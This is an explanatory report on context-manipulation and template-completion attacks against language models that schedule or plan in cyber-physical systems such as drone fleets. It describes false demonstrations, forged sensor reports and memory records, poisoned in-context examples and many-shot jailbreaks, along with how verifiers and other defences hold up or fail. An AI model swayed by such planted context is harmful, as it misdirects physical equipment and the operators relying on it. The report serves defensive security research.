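# Template-completion and context-manipulation attacks on language models that make decisions in cyber-physical systems

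## What does a language model decide in a physical system, and who can write to its prompt?

In a cyber-physical system, such as a drone network or a power grid, computers sense and control physical equipment. Conventional control software runs most of these systems, often with machine-learning models that each do one narrow job, such as predicting when a pump will fail. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. In the past few years, engineers have also tried using them as schedulers, planners and operators' assistants in these systems.

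A language model's context is all the text it reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, data, earlier turns of a conversation, and the results of any tools it has called. Someone who can write part of that text may be able to bias the model's decision without giving it an instruction. Context manipulation is the general term for this, and it covers changes to examples, history, memory or data. In a template-completion attack, the attacker sets up a pattern in the context that the model continues to the attacker's advantage.

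### What the model is there to decide

Language models are too slow to keep a drone level or a motor at speed. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of work on models inside control systems, found that the model commonly sets goals, limits, schedules and plans over seconds to minutes, while a conventional controller makes the millisecond adjustments. Its examples include regulating voltage on a distribution grid, timing traffic signals, tuning the controllers of a truck platoon and assigning roles in a drone swarm.

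A language model's role in a physical system can be classified by how directly it controls the machinery. In the least direct role, it only interprets goals and logs, turning them into a formal description that a controller can use. In more direct roles, it supervises by choosing targets and operating modes, or plans by splitting a job into steps and coordinating several machines. In the most direct role, it outputs the motor actions itself. Engineers can offer weaker guarantees as the model's control becomes more direct.

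Much of this is still research, and Du and Chan complain that the systems are rarely evaluated outside simulation. Industrial practice looks more cautious. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US agencies and partners in six other countries, describes language models as typically used at the business levels of an industrial site, potentially on exported data, and simpler predictive models as used closer to the equipment. It already lists prompt injection among the risks.

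In at least one case, language models have chosen where a real machine goes. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars along waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had generated from orbital images and slope data (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Engineers first ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables (measurements and status reports that equipment sends to its operator). This kind of check is a gate, a step outside the model that determines whether a proposed action goes ahead.

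### Once around the loop

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) built a small controller for a TurtleBot3 robot running ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software whose programs exchange messages on named channels. A laser scanner measures 360 distances. One program groups them into eight directions, keeps the shortest distance in each, and writes a plain description that marks each direction as "close" or "clear". A second program pastes that description, without the raw distances, into the model's instructions. The model answers with a label such as "move forward", "turn left" or "stop", and fixed code converts the label into a velocity command.

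In *LLM-Enabled In-Context Learning for Data Collection Scheduling in UAV-assisted Sensor Networks* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a drone collects data from sensors on the ground, and a language model picks which sensor comes next. Software then records the choice, the state of the sensors and the number of data packets lost, and adds them to the next prompt. A follow-up, *From Prompts to Protection* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), stresses that the model never calculates these losses. The drone or a nearby server measures them and appends a summary to the prompt, so the model's feedback on its choices comes from other software.

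Du and Chan put the loop into two equations, here slightly simplified:

θ(tₖ) = Λ(D(tₖ), c(tₖ))

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ)), until the next call at tₖ₊₁

At time tₖ, the model Λ takes data D and other context c and returns settings θ. The fast controller κ uses those settings to compute commands u from the machine's state x until the model returns new ones. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the old settings. Du and Chan write the model's output as the ideal setting plus an error δ. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, the error changes the command by at most a constant times the size of δ, so a small error does limited harm. To guarantee stability, they assume that large errors are rare.

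That assumption is reasonable for a model that sometimes blunders, but it is a poor one when an attacker edits D or c, because the attacker chooses the error and can repeat it at every call. Stability is also only part of what an operator wants, since a drone can fly steadily to the wrong sensor.

### A scheduling prompt

Emami and colleagues build each prompt from a goal, input data, rules, examples, an output and feedback. A toy version might look like this:

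```
Goal: pick the next sensor to visit so that few packets are lost.
Rules: a queue overflows at 40 packets; a poor channel loses data.
Example: A queue 35, good channel; B queue 6, good channel. Pick: A.
Last result: visited C, 4 packets lost.
Now: A queue 12, good channel; B queue 38, good channel;
     C queue 20, poor channel.
Pick:
```

The "Example" line is a demonstration, which pairs an input with the desired output. Nobody has trained the model on this drone. It picks up the task from the instructions and the demonstration, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). This ability is called in-context learning, and it appeals to engineers because they can change the task by editing a few lines of text.

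Before the text reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, markup that labels each part as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The system part usually holds the operator's standing instruction, such as to schedule a drone and do nothing else. The whole toy prompt would probably be sent as a single user message. If so, the markup would not distinguish a demonstration that an engineer checked from one that somebody slipped in. The markup also never shows whether a number is true.

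In the prompt above, B is the sensible choice because its queue is two packets short of overflowing. Suppose someone adds a second example in which the drone skips a nearly full sensor and picks one with a poor channel. The new example doesn't order the model to do anything, but it conflicts with the rules. Emami and colleagues tried roughly this on their simulated drone, and packet loss rose. If someone instead changes B's queue length from 38 to 3, a model that then skips B is reasoning correctly from a false number.

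### Who can write to each part

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces where outside text enters such a system. The robot works with a nearby server, which assembles the prompt and sends it to a model in the cloud. Data enters or leaves the protected part of the system at six points: the user's interface, the link to the cloud model, an external camera, outside services such as maps or weather, the wireless link to the robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings. The attackers considered range from a careless user to someone who fits hardware between a camera and the robot's computer, and none starts with privileged access to the server.

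That last assumption matters for demonstrations. This design stores them on the server, in the same store as the system instruction and the safety rules, so an outsider would have to break in before changing them. Emami's scheduler is more open because its set of examples includes feedback from earlier steps, so anyone who can falsify a result report can in effect write a demonstration.

Attackers can also write to a model's prompt through logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) starts from the fact that security logs record what attackers do, so once a model reads the log, the attacker controls part of its prompt. *LogJack* (2026) extends this to models that diagnose faults in cloud services and can run repair commands. Both papers concern computer operations, and a plant's alarm log would be exposed in the same way only where outsiders can influence its text.

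| Part of the context | What it holds | Who could alter it, and with what access |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction | The model's role and standing limits | An intruder who can write to the server's prompt store; someone who intercepts traffic to the cloud model; in Dorzhiev's robot, anyone who can publish scanner messages |
| Task description | The goal and rules of the present job | The operator; someone with a stolen login; someone who alters the request in transit |
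| Demonstrations | Worked examples | An intruder in the prompt store; where software reuses past results as examples, anyone who can falsify those results |
| Telemetry | Sensor readings and equipment status | Someone on the robot's network or radio link; someone who tampers with a sensor, or with the scene in front of it |
| Feedback log | Past decisions and their outcomes | Someone who can forge status messages; for security and cloud logs, an outsider whose activity leaves entries |
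| Memory | Notes and summaries from earlier cycles | Anyone whose text entered an earlier cycle, if software saved it; an intruder on the server |
| Tool results | Answers from maps, databases and other services | Whoever runs, hijacks or impersonates the service; anyone who can edit the content it returns |
| Messages from other agents | Plans and reports from other models or robots | Whoever controls one of those agents or its channel |

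The access listed in the right-hand column varies widely. Placing a sign in a corridor takes no computer skills. Forging Dorzhiev's scanner messages requires access to the robot's internal network, which does not authenticate messages by default, and an attacker with that access could also send commands directly to the wheels. Dorzhiev concedes this but argues that forging scanner messages is stealthier, because the model itself issues the harmful command, the log shows an obstacle that justifies it, and a monitor that trusts commands approved by the model lets it through. Turning on authentication would block this particular attack.

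A single successful attack on a model's memory can have lasting effects. Nagaraja and colleagues note that hostile text in the session store returns each time software builds a prompt from it, with no further effort by the attacker. The long-term mission summary that Emami and colleagues propose for long flights would presumably have the same weakness. Du and Chan warn that when several agents share a job, one compromised agent can spread errors to the others before anyone notices.

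### Attacks the model cannot see

Some attacks never appear in the model's context. If someone changes a command on the radio link after the model has answered, the model cannot prevent the change, and using a better model would not help.

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, built a benchmark around this distinction. It covers software agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, and involves no physical equipment. They define the context at step t as

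cₜ = (h, p, Sₜ, R≤ₜ)

where h is the fixed system instruction, p the user's task, Sₜ the descriptions of the available tools and R≤ₜ the tool responses so far. The model chooses its action from cₜ alone. They call the edge of cₜ the observation boundary, and they sort attacks by the surface at which the attacker gets in. The last column below gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal set for that test, averaged over nine models.

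| Entry surface | What the attacker controls | Attack types | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model/agent | The user's task and content that feeds into it | 4 | 58.3% |
| Client | The software that parses messages and assembles the context | 7 | 67.7% |
| Server/tool | Tool descriptions, tool responses and the server's behaviour | 11 | 62.5% |
| Transport | Data in transit, address lookup and the state of the connection | 3 | 71.4% |

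Overall attack success rates ran from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. The table is not a reliable ranking of surfaces, as Birhan and colleagues warn. The transport row covers only three attack types, one of which redirects the connection to another endpoint and succeeded every time against every model. Opus 4.7 resisted all 15 attempts at direct prompt injection, but transport attacks succeeded against it 73.3% of the time.

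An entry surface is also different from the observation boundary. Someone who breaks into the client can change what the model reads or bypass the model altogether. Similarly, someone who breaks into a robot's network can forge scanner data, which ends up as text in the prompt, or forge a wheel command, which never reaches the model.

### Jailbreaks, injections and "template completion"

Three older terms overlap with the attacks in this report. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Standard prompt injection plants an instruction in text the model reads, so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. False data injection falsifies telemetry so that the estimate of a system's state is wrong but the usual error checks still pass.

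Researchers use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. Dorzhiev counts forged scanner data as prompt injection in a broad sense. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) reserve prompt injection for inputs that override, modify or conflict with the original instructions, but discuss it under the heading of jailbreaks. Emami and colleagues call a misleading scheduling example a jailbreak, although it contains no request that a model would refuse.

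Emami and colleagues took the phrase "template completion" from a survey of jailbreaks by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*. There it names a family of attacks that need no access to the model's internals and that hide a forbidden request inside a harmless-looking frame. The survey divides the family into three kinds:

- Scenario nesting puts the request inside a story, a role or a half-finished document, such as a table with blanks for the model to fill.
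- Context-based attacks place examples in the context in which a model has already answered harmful questions, so that the next answer follows suit.
- Code injection splits the request into pieces of a program, and the model puts it back together while working through the code.

The success rates in the survey come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 and are now out of date. Yi and colleagues already expected developers to make these attacks less effective by training models against them. But refusal training only helps when a request contains something to refuse, and a request to visit sensor C before sensor B does not. From here on, "template-completion attack" covers both the jailbreaks that Yi and colleagues describe and patterns that bias an ordinary decision such as a schedule, a route or a setpoint.

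## What did the attack do to a drone that collects sensor data?

The false scheduling example comes from a simulation study that Emami and colleagues first released in April 2025. They designed their system for search and rescue, with sensors spread over a disaster area. Researchers often build schedulers for this job with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error over many simulated flights. But training takes time that a rescue team may not have, and a scheduler trained in simulation can do badly at a real site. Emami and colleagues used a language model instead because it can start from a written description of the task. They call the system In-Context Learning-based Data Collection Scheduling (ICLDC).

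### How the scheduler works

The drone follows a fixed route, and the model only decides which sensor transmits next. Each sensor keeps its readings in a queue until the drone collects them, and once the queue is full, new readings push data out. The radio link also matters. A sensor almost directly below the drone probably has a clear line of sight to it, while one at a shallow angle is more likely to have a weak channel. The sensor with the fullest queue often doesn't have the best channel.

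At each step, the drone sends the sensors' queue lengths and channel conditions to a model on a nearby server. The model turns these into a task description and uses it to pick a sensor. Once in range, the drone broadcasts the sensor's ID, and the sensor replies with its data and a status report on its queue and channel. The next task description includes the outcome as feedback.

With some probability, the drone picks a sensor at random instead of using the model, and that probability shrinks as the run goes on. Reinforcement learning uses the same method to try out options before settling on a policy. As a result, packet loss is high at the start of a run even without an attack, so a comparison of attacked and normal runs has to go beyond the first few steps.

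### What a bad choice costs

Emami and colleagues count two kinds of loss. If the drone picks sensor k, the cost of that step is

C = f(k) + the sum of g(j) over every other sensor j

f(k) = 1 if γₖ ≤ γ*, and 0 otherwise

g(j) = 1 if qⱼ > D, and 0 otherwise

Here γₖ is the channel gain of the chosen sensor, γ* is the threshold it has to exceed, qⱼ is the queue length of sensor j, and D is the queue limit. So the drone loses one point for reading a sensor over a bad channel and one point for each sensor it leaves waiting with an overfull queue.

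This is a tidied version of the printed objective, which evaluates the overflow term only when the drone reads sensor j, when the term is zero by definition. The paper also uses γ for path loss in one equation and for channel gain in the next, although a high path loss means a bad channel. The surrounding prose makes the intention clear enough.

This example applies the rule above to three sensors with a queue limit of 40, using made-up numbers. X has a good channel and 45 packets waiting, Y has a good channel and 20, and Z has a bad channel and 10.

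| The drone picks | Loss from a bad channel | Loss from overfull queues | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 (X) | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 1 (X) | 2 |

Choosing Z is the worst option, but choosing Y does half as much damage and looks reasonable to anyone who checks only the channel. X also adds a one-point penalty at every further step until the drone reads it.

The cost formula counts events but ignores their size, so a queue of 41 adds as much to the cost as a queue of 400. With ten sensors, the cost of a single step can never exceed ten, however effective the attack is.

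### The false example

The attacker in this study can't see the model's weights and can only send it text. Normally the model follows a prompt to choose sensors with good channels and long queues, and it sends the drone to X first. The attacker adds a worked example that lists the same three sensors with a schedule starting with Z, and the model then starts its own schedule with Z. With the toy numbers, the cost of the first visit rises from 0 to 2.

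The published example combines a bad schedule with a short instruction to prioritise bad channels. Emami and colleagues don't test a version without the instruction, so the model might be copying the schedule's pattern or obeying the instruction. This matters for defence because a filter that looks for suspicious instructions could catch this one but would miss an example that only showed a bad schedule.

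As a safeguard, ICLDC's system prompt sets out the model's role, constraints and ethical guidelines, and the algorithm restricts the model to scheduling so that nobody can switch it to an unrelated or harmful role. But the attack stays within that role, since sending the drone to Z is still scheduling.

Emami and colleagues also mention a second possible goal: making the drone favour sensors that the attacker has compromised. The cost function would often not reflect this. If the compromised sensor has a good channel and no other queue is over its limit, visiting it does not raise the cost, even though the drone collects the attacker's false readings first.

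The largest gap in the attack description is how the example gets into the operator's prompt. According to the paper, the attacker uses a standard query interface. But a query normally goes into the sender's own conversation with the model, which is separate from the drone's. The attacker would need to share a session with the drone, write to where the server keeps its examples, alter the drone's request on its way to the server, or falsify the feedback. Each would require a different defense.

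### What the simulation found

The experiments were simulated in custom Python code. The main runs placed ten sensors at random in a square 100 metres across, with a queue limit of 40, and lasted 20 time steps. The main model was GPT-4o-mini. Emami and colleagues also tried o3-mini, which did about equally well, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they discuss the differences between models only for normal operation.

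The paper's headline result, a cut of about 56% in cumulative packet loss, was measured without an attacker and against a weak baseline called Maximum Channel Gain. This baseline also uses a language model but has it favour the sensor with the strongest channel and ignore the queues, so it disregards one of the two terms in the cost. A scheduler that considers both terms ought to beat it. If Y's channel were slightly stronger than X's in the example above, the baseline would pick Y and let X overflow.

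The evidence for the attack's effect is two charts. One compares the cost at each time step in normal and attacked runs, and the other repeats the comparison as the number of sensors grows. Emami and colleagues call the damage significant but give no percentage, and they don't report how many runs the curves are based on. They also don't discuss whether the attacked scheduler recovers. It might, because after the drone visits Z, the next prompt should contain a record that the visit lost packets, which could lead a capable model to discount the false example.

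The study provides reasonable evidence that a false example can worsen this scheduler's choices in simulation, but it doesn't report by how much. It tested a model from 2024. Newer models may be better at detecting that an example contradicts the stated rules, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

### The verifier in the journal version

A later version appeared in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in 2025. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using a rule-based verifier to prevent unsafe actions. This version also loses fewer packets than a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning method and a fairer baseline than Maximum Channel Gain.

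Homaei and colleagues cite no attack figures for this gate and still list manipulated task descriptions as a weakness of ICLDC. Emami is a co-author, so this is probably a fair account of the system's current state.

Whether such a verifier would stop the false example depends on its rules. A verifier that only blocks dangerous or impossible actions would let the drone read Z, because Z exists, the drone can reach it, and reading it doesn't cause a crash. A stricter rule might forbid reading a sensor over a bad channel whenever a sensor with a good channel is waiting. That would block Z, but an attacker could switch to an example favouring Y, which passes the rule and is still a point worse.

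The verifier could instead use the formula to score every option and reject any choice but the best. This would work against a false example, because the example doesn't change the queue and channel data. It would also make the model unnecessary for that step, since ten short sums would give the answer. The model is only worth having if it can do something the formula can't, such as planning several visits ahead, and those choices are the hardest to verify with a simple check.

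### Does the follow-up mitigate the attack?

Emami and colleagues returned to the scheduler in *From Prompts to Protection*, a 2026 paper on public-safety drones in *IEEE Wireless Communications*. According to its abstract, the framework reduces packet loss "while also mitigating potential jailbreaking vulnerabilities". They also mention the resilience of decisions made with language models in the introduction.

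The results suggest the opposite. In the case study, the attack "substantially degrades performance", and the section opens with the stated aim of showing that the scheduler is vulnerable. The evidence is again two charts. Their captions match those in the 2025 paper word for word, so this is probably the same experiment.

The case study reports that ICLDC consistently has the lowest cost as the number of sensors grows, but this compares ICLDC in normal operation with ICLDC under attack. Any attack that did damage would produce the same result, so it is not evidence that ICLDC is robust.

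The follow-up describes three protective measures: rules filter the model's choices, the model picks from a short list of possible actions, and the feedback comes from outside measurements. These may be the mitigation mentioned in the abstract. However, the abstract shouldn't count as evidence of a working defence, because the case study never compares the attack with and without these measures, and the paper lists robustness against such attacks as a topic for future research.

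### False sensor reports in a drone swarm

More recent work from overlapping teams does give numbers, but for a related attack. *LLM-Centric Agentic AI for UAV Swarms* (Emami, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) moves from one drone to several and introduces the "Priority Manipulation Attack", which falsifies the sensor reports that the model reads but leaves the demonstrations unchanged. Homaei and colleagues repeated the attack on a different model in October 2026 and measured the results much more carefully.

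In the simulation, three drones serve 20 sensors for 30 steps of five seconds each. Each sensor can hold 60 packets and gains an average of 2.6 per step, and a successful visit removes up to 24. The measure of loss counts every packet that overflows, plus one for each failed transmission, which makes it closer to real packet loss than the measure in the 2025 study. The scheduler is Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, running on a single consumer graphics card.

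In the basic version of the attack, the attacker sits on the link between the software that writes the sensor report and the software that builds the prompt. For the sensors it wants the drone to visit, the attacker triples the reported queue and divides the reported path loss and remaining battery energy by three. It does the reverse for the urgent sensors. In the earlier example, X's queue of 45 would be reported as 15 and Y's queue of 20 as 60.

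Without any defence, the attack raised the average loss from 39.93 packets per run to 124.97, or 3.13 times as many. Homaei and colleagues averaged over 30 pairs of runs, and both runs in a pair had the same random events, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

The attack success rate in the same runs was only 6.6%. Homaei and colleagues count a success only when all three drones go exactly where the attacker wanted, which would happen by chance once in 8,000 steps. Sending one drone to the wrong place doesn't count but still loses packets, so anyone reading the success rate alone would badly underestimate the harm.

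The earlier swarm paper had reported a much larger effect of 14.2 times. Homaei and colleagues attribute the difference to the scheduler. When they replaced the language model with a fixed rule, the same attack multiplied losses by 13.8, from 34.4 packets to 473.5. On this rough comparison, the language model lost slightly more packets than the fixed rule without the attack but was much less vulnerable to it.

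Ratios like these also depend on the radio links. With the fixed rule, better links reduced losses under attack from 511.7 packets to 432.6, but the ratio rose from 6.4 to 52.5 because losses without an attack fell by a much larger proportion, from 79.5 to 8.2. A claim that an attack makes things "14 times worse" is therefore hard to interpret without the packet counts.

Homaei and colleagues also tested a safety check similar to the verifier that the ICLDC papers leave untested. The check depends only on which sensors the drones have visited, so false sensor reports can't affect it. If the proposed schedule would leave any sensor unvisited for more than 18 steps, the check redirects a drone to whichever sensor within reach has gone unvisited longest. Under attack, this reduced the average loss to 93.10 packets, removing 37.5% of the extra loss caused by the attack. The check limits how long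 a sensor can go unvisited but doesn't detect attacks. In normal operation, it adds less than one lost packet per run.

A cryptographic tag on each report exposed every falsified one, and the attacker lost nearly all control over the schedule. But the system replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted, and under a continuous attack that report grew steadily older. Average losses rose to 223.97 packets, well above the figure with no defence. The weakness lies in the reuse of old reports, and Homaei and colleagues limit their conclusion to this replacement rule.

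The test most like the original false example targeted the scheduler's memory. Each prompt includes the last five decision records, which pair a sensor report with the schedule chosen and the packets lost. Homaei and colleagues had an attacker add a forged record to this memory but leave the current sensor data intact. With all five defences running, the attacker's exact schedule came up in 1.6% of steps, compared with 0.2% or less for the false-report attacks against the same defences. Yet the average loss was 38.00 packets, no higher than in normal operation. The forged record apparently gave the attacker a little influence but did no measurable harm. It's unclear how much of that result is due to the model, because there was no run with the defences off. The model may have followed the record only when doing so was harmless, or the safety check may have repaired its worse choices.

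## Why do a few false examples change a model's decision?

Emami's drone scheduler made worse choices after reading one false example, but a forged record in the memory of Homaei's drone swarm did no measurable harm. The outcome may have depended partly on how many other examples the prompt held and partly on how different the false one was from them. A simplified account of in-context learning makes both effects easy to calculate.

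### In-context learning as one step of regression

Large language models are transformers, neural networks whose attention layers combine information from different parts of a text and give more weight to the parts that match best. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with a single, simplified attention layer on regression problems, each with its own hidden rule linking an input x to a number y. Every prompt contained n solved examples followed by a new input, x_q, for which the model had to predict y.

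The trained layer performed the same as one step of gradient descent, the standard way to fit a model to data by adjusting its settings in the direction that reduces the error. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that such a layer can't do better on this task.

The step itself is short. Suppose the rule is y = w·x and the fit starts from w = 0. The average squared error is

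E(w) = (1/2n) × sum of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0, its slope is −(1/n) × sum of yᵢxᵢ. One step of size 1 in the downhill direction therefore gives

w = (1/n) × sum of yᵢxᵢ

prediction = w·x_q = (1/n) × sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

So the prediction is a weighted average of the examples' outputs, or labels. The weight xᵢ·x_q is large when an example's input xᵢ points in the same direction as the new input x_q, and an unrelated example contributes nothing.

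If there are ten examples and every x is 1, the prediction is a plain average. Here, a positive prediction means "go" and a negative one means "stop".

| Labels in the prompt | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Nine of 1, one of −19 | −10 | −1 |
| Nine of 1, one of −1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Four of 1, six of −1 | −2 | −0.2 |

One false label of −19 reverses the decision. If the software accepts only labels of 1 and −1, the attacker needs six false labels out of ten to reverse it. More generally, if every label must lie between −B and B, changing k of the n labels moves their average by at most 2kB/n.

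A choice from a fixed list, such as which sensor to visit, is already limited in this way. A number in a feedback log, such as packets lost, has no limit unless software imposes one. Limiting only the labels is not enough when the attacker can write the whole example, because a label of −1 with an input of 19 contributes the same −19. Limits also help little in a short prompt, because one false demonstration out of two makes up half of the average.

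### Hijacking the prediction with a single example

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, turned this arithmetic into a theorem. They let the attacker replace one example and name any prediction, y_bad, that the model should give. The trained layer also multiplies the inputs by a learned matrix, W. Solving its formula for the false label gives

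y_adv = (n × y_bad − sum over the other examples of yᵢ(xᵢ·Wx_q)) / (x_adv·Wx_q)

If W changes nothing, every x is 1, and the target is −1, then this equals (−10 − 9)/1 = −19, the label in the table. The attacker can also keep an ordinary label and solve for the input. Either the input or the label can therefore look normal, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that both will, so a range check may catch the false example.

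The attacker needs to know the other examples, the new input and the model's weights, because the formula uses all of them. The attack works because the layer cannot detect and discard outliers. A median would be more resistant, because the median of nine 1s and one −19 is still 1.

Anwar and colleagues also attacked small transformers built like GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained only on regression. Each prompt held 40 examples, and the researchers used the models' weights to search for the most effective changes. Altering one input was usually enough to bring the prediction close to their target, but when they altered labels instead, they generally had to change several. Longer prompts made the models more robust to a fixed number of altered examples but not to a fixed share of them, as k/n in the simple formula would suggest. Training the models on attacked prompts with three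 altered examples also made them much more robust to attacks that altered seven.

### Where the account stops

The simple formula fails even on these small transformers. When Anwar and colleagues used it to calculate false examples, the predictions became less accurate but did not match the attacker's target. The larger models were evidently doing something other than a single step of regression.

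The gap is wider for a real language model. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B. It found that the two change the model's outputs in different ways and respond differently to the order of the examples, which has no effect in the formula above. The paper calls their equivalence "an open hypothesis".

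The idea has still helped people design defences. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats a run of harmful examples as a kind of training and adds one optimised safe example to counteract it, though it describes this comparison to training as only an approximation.

The formula's biggest omission is prior knowledge. It starts from w = 0, whereas a language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet and can classify "a wonderful film" as praise without a demonstration.

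### Do models copy the labels or only the format?

Prior knowledge explains a result that seems to rule out these attacks. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The regression formula predicts a sharp fall, since equal numbers of 1 and −1 average to zero. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the model which answers are possible, what the inputs look like and how to format a reply.

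Even if correct labels hardly matter, false examples could still change a model's decision, because an attacker would make them agree with each other. With random labels in a two-way task, about half are right by chance, and the wrong ones form no pattern that a model could follow.

Several groups have tested this by flipping the labels, so that positive reviews are marked negative and negative ones positive. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) found that accuracy was usually significantly worse with flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models of several designs could learn a flipped task from examples alone.

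In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. Small models may adopt flipped labels only partially. Those in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) followed the flipped labels in only about half of their answers on two sets of film reviews, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

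Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, read off the answer that a model would have given if it had stopped at each layer, to find where false demonstrations take effect. Early layers gave similar answers after true and false demonstrations, but past a certain layer, accuracy steadily fell after false ones. Attention components in the late layers that copy false information from earlier examples seem to be part of the cause, because disabling them reduced the loss of accuracy.

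### When every example gives the same answer

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that giving every demonstration the same label does more damage than labeling them at random. Six models saw eight such demonstrations, then had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When the correct answer was the missing label, accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six. Even with balanced labels, some of these models were barely better than guessing, so their drop is weak evidence. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 86% to 0%.

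Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the answers right when seven of the eight demonstrations carried the misleading label, but it got none right when all eight did. Under the averaging account, the decision would have reversed once most of the labels were misleading, yet a single demonstration with the other label preserved a good part of the accuracy.

When Liu then used nonsense words as labels, four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the right answer. The demonstrations seem to act as a list of permitted answers, which fits what Min and colleagues found. Random labels do little harm because the right answer is still on the list, but it is missing when the labels are identical, which does a lot of harm. In a scheduling prompt, the equivalent of identical labels would be examples that all pick sensor C, even if C was right each time.

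Liu tested this only on classification and small models, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. They were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In a side test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has had that training, a chat template cut the loss of accuracy to 18 percentage points, although the benefit varied between model families.

### Are larger models safer?

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the examples' labels and found that accuracy dropped in large models but generally not in small ones. The exception was a task that involved sorting sentences into subjective and objective, where models of every size followed the flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the comparison with 16 examples per prompt and also found larger models easier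 to sway.

The useful ability to learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples also lets a model learn a false one. Many of the small models instead relied on what they had learned in training.

Other kinds of bad example hurt small models more. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of demonstrations and gave each altered input its correct label. These demonstrations could still substantially reduce accuracy on sentiment, logic and maths problems, especially in smaller models. So a larger model may be better at ignoring noise but more likely to follow a consistent false rule.

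The evidence on depth, the number of layers, is also mixed. Anwar and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from more layers, but *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) found that deeper models needed more misleading context before they changed their answers. That study placed factually correct but misleading text before a question. Anwar and colleagues used a much harder test, optimising their false examples against each model.

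### Poisoned examples with true labels

An attacker can also search for the most harmful alteration. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, ICLPoison, which leaves every label true and changes at most five words, characters or word fragments in each example's input. It resembles the attack on the regression layer that keeps the label ordinary and relies on the input for its effect.

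In the ICLPoison attack, the attacker can access the pool of examples a system draws from but doesn't know which model the system uses, so they test changes to the examples on a stand-in model they can inspect. The attack measures how far each change to an example moves the model's internal state at every layer, then picks the change whose smallest shift across the layers is largest. One version replaces words with near-synonyms, so the altered text can look harmless to a person.

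In the results below, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt contains five demonstrations, and every example in the pool is poisoned.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama2-7B accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Random labels | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| True labels, synonyms swapped | 18.5% | 81.5% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so at 18.5% Llama2-7B mostly gave the wrong option or an answer that was neither option. GPT-4 lost much less, about 10 points on average across tasks. GPT-4 is larger, but He and colleagues also had to use Llama2-7B in its place when they poisoned the examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

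The same experiments weaken the claim that random labels are harmless. He et al. report that random labels reduce accuracy by less than 7%, but in their own results, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 43.6% when it sorted Twitter messages into four emotions. Random labels are wrong more often when there are more labels to choose from.

Accuracy on the film reviews still fell by more than 7% when only a tenth of the pool was poisoned. When software draws five examples at random, only about 41% of prompts contain at least one poisoned example (1 − 0.9⁵), so the average loss in those prompts must be more than twice as large.

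These models are outdated, and the study's figures don't apply to current ones. But the tasks were ordinary classification, which gave the models nothing to refuse, so the study is more relevant to a scheduler than most jailbreak research is.

### How success grows with the number of examples

The best-known attack built from examples gets models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) describes prompts containing up to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by a new request. The attack drew insults and weapons instructions from Claude 2.0, and tests on GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that time showed similar trends.

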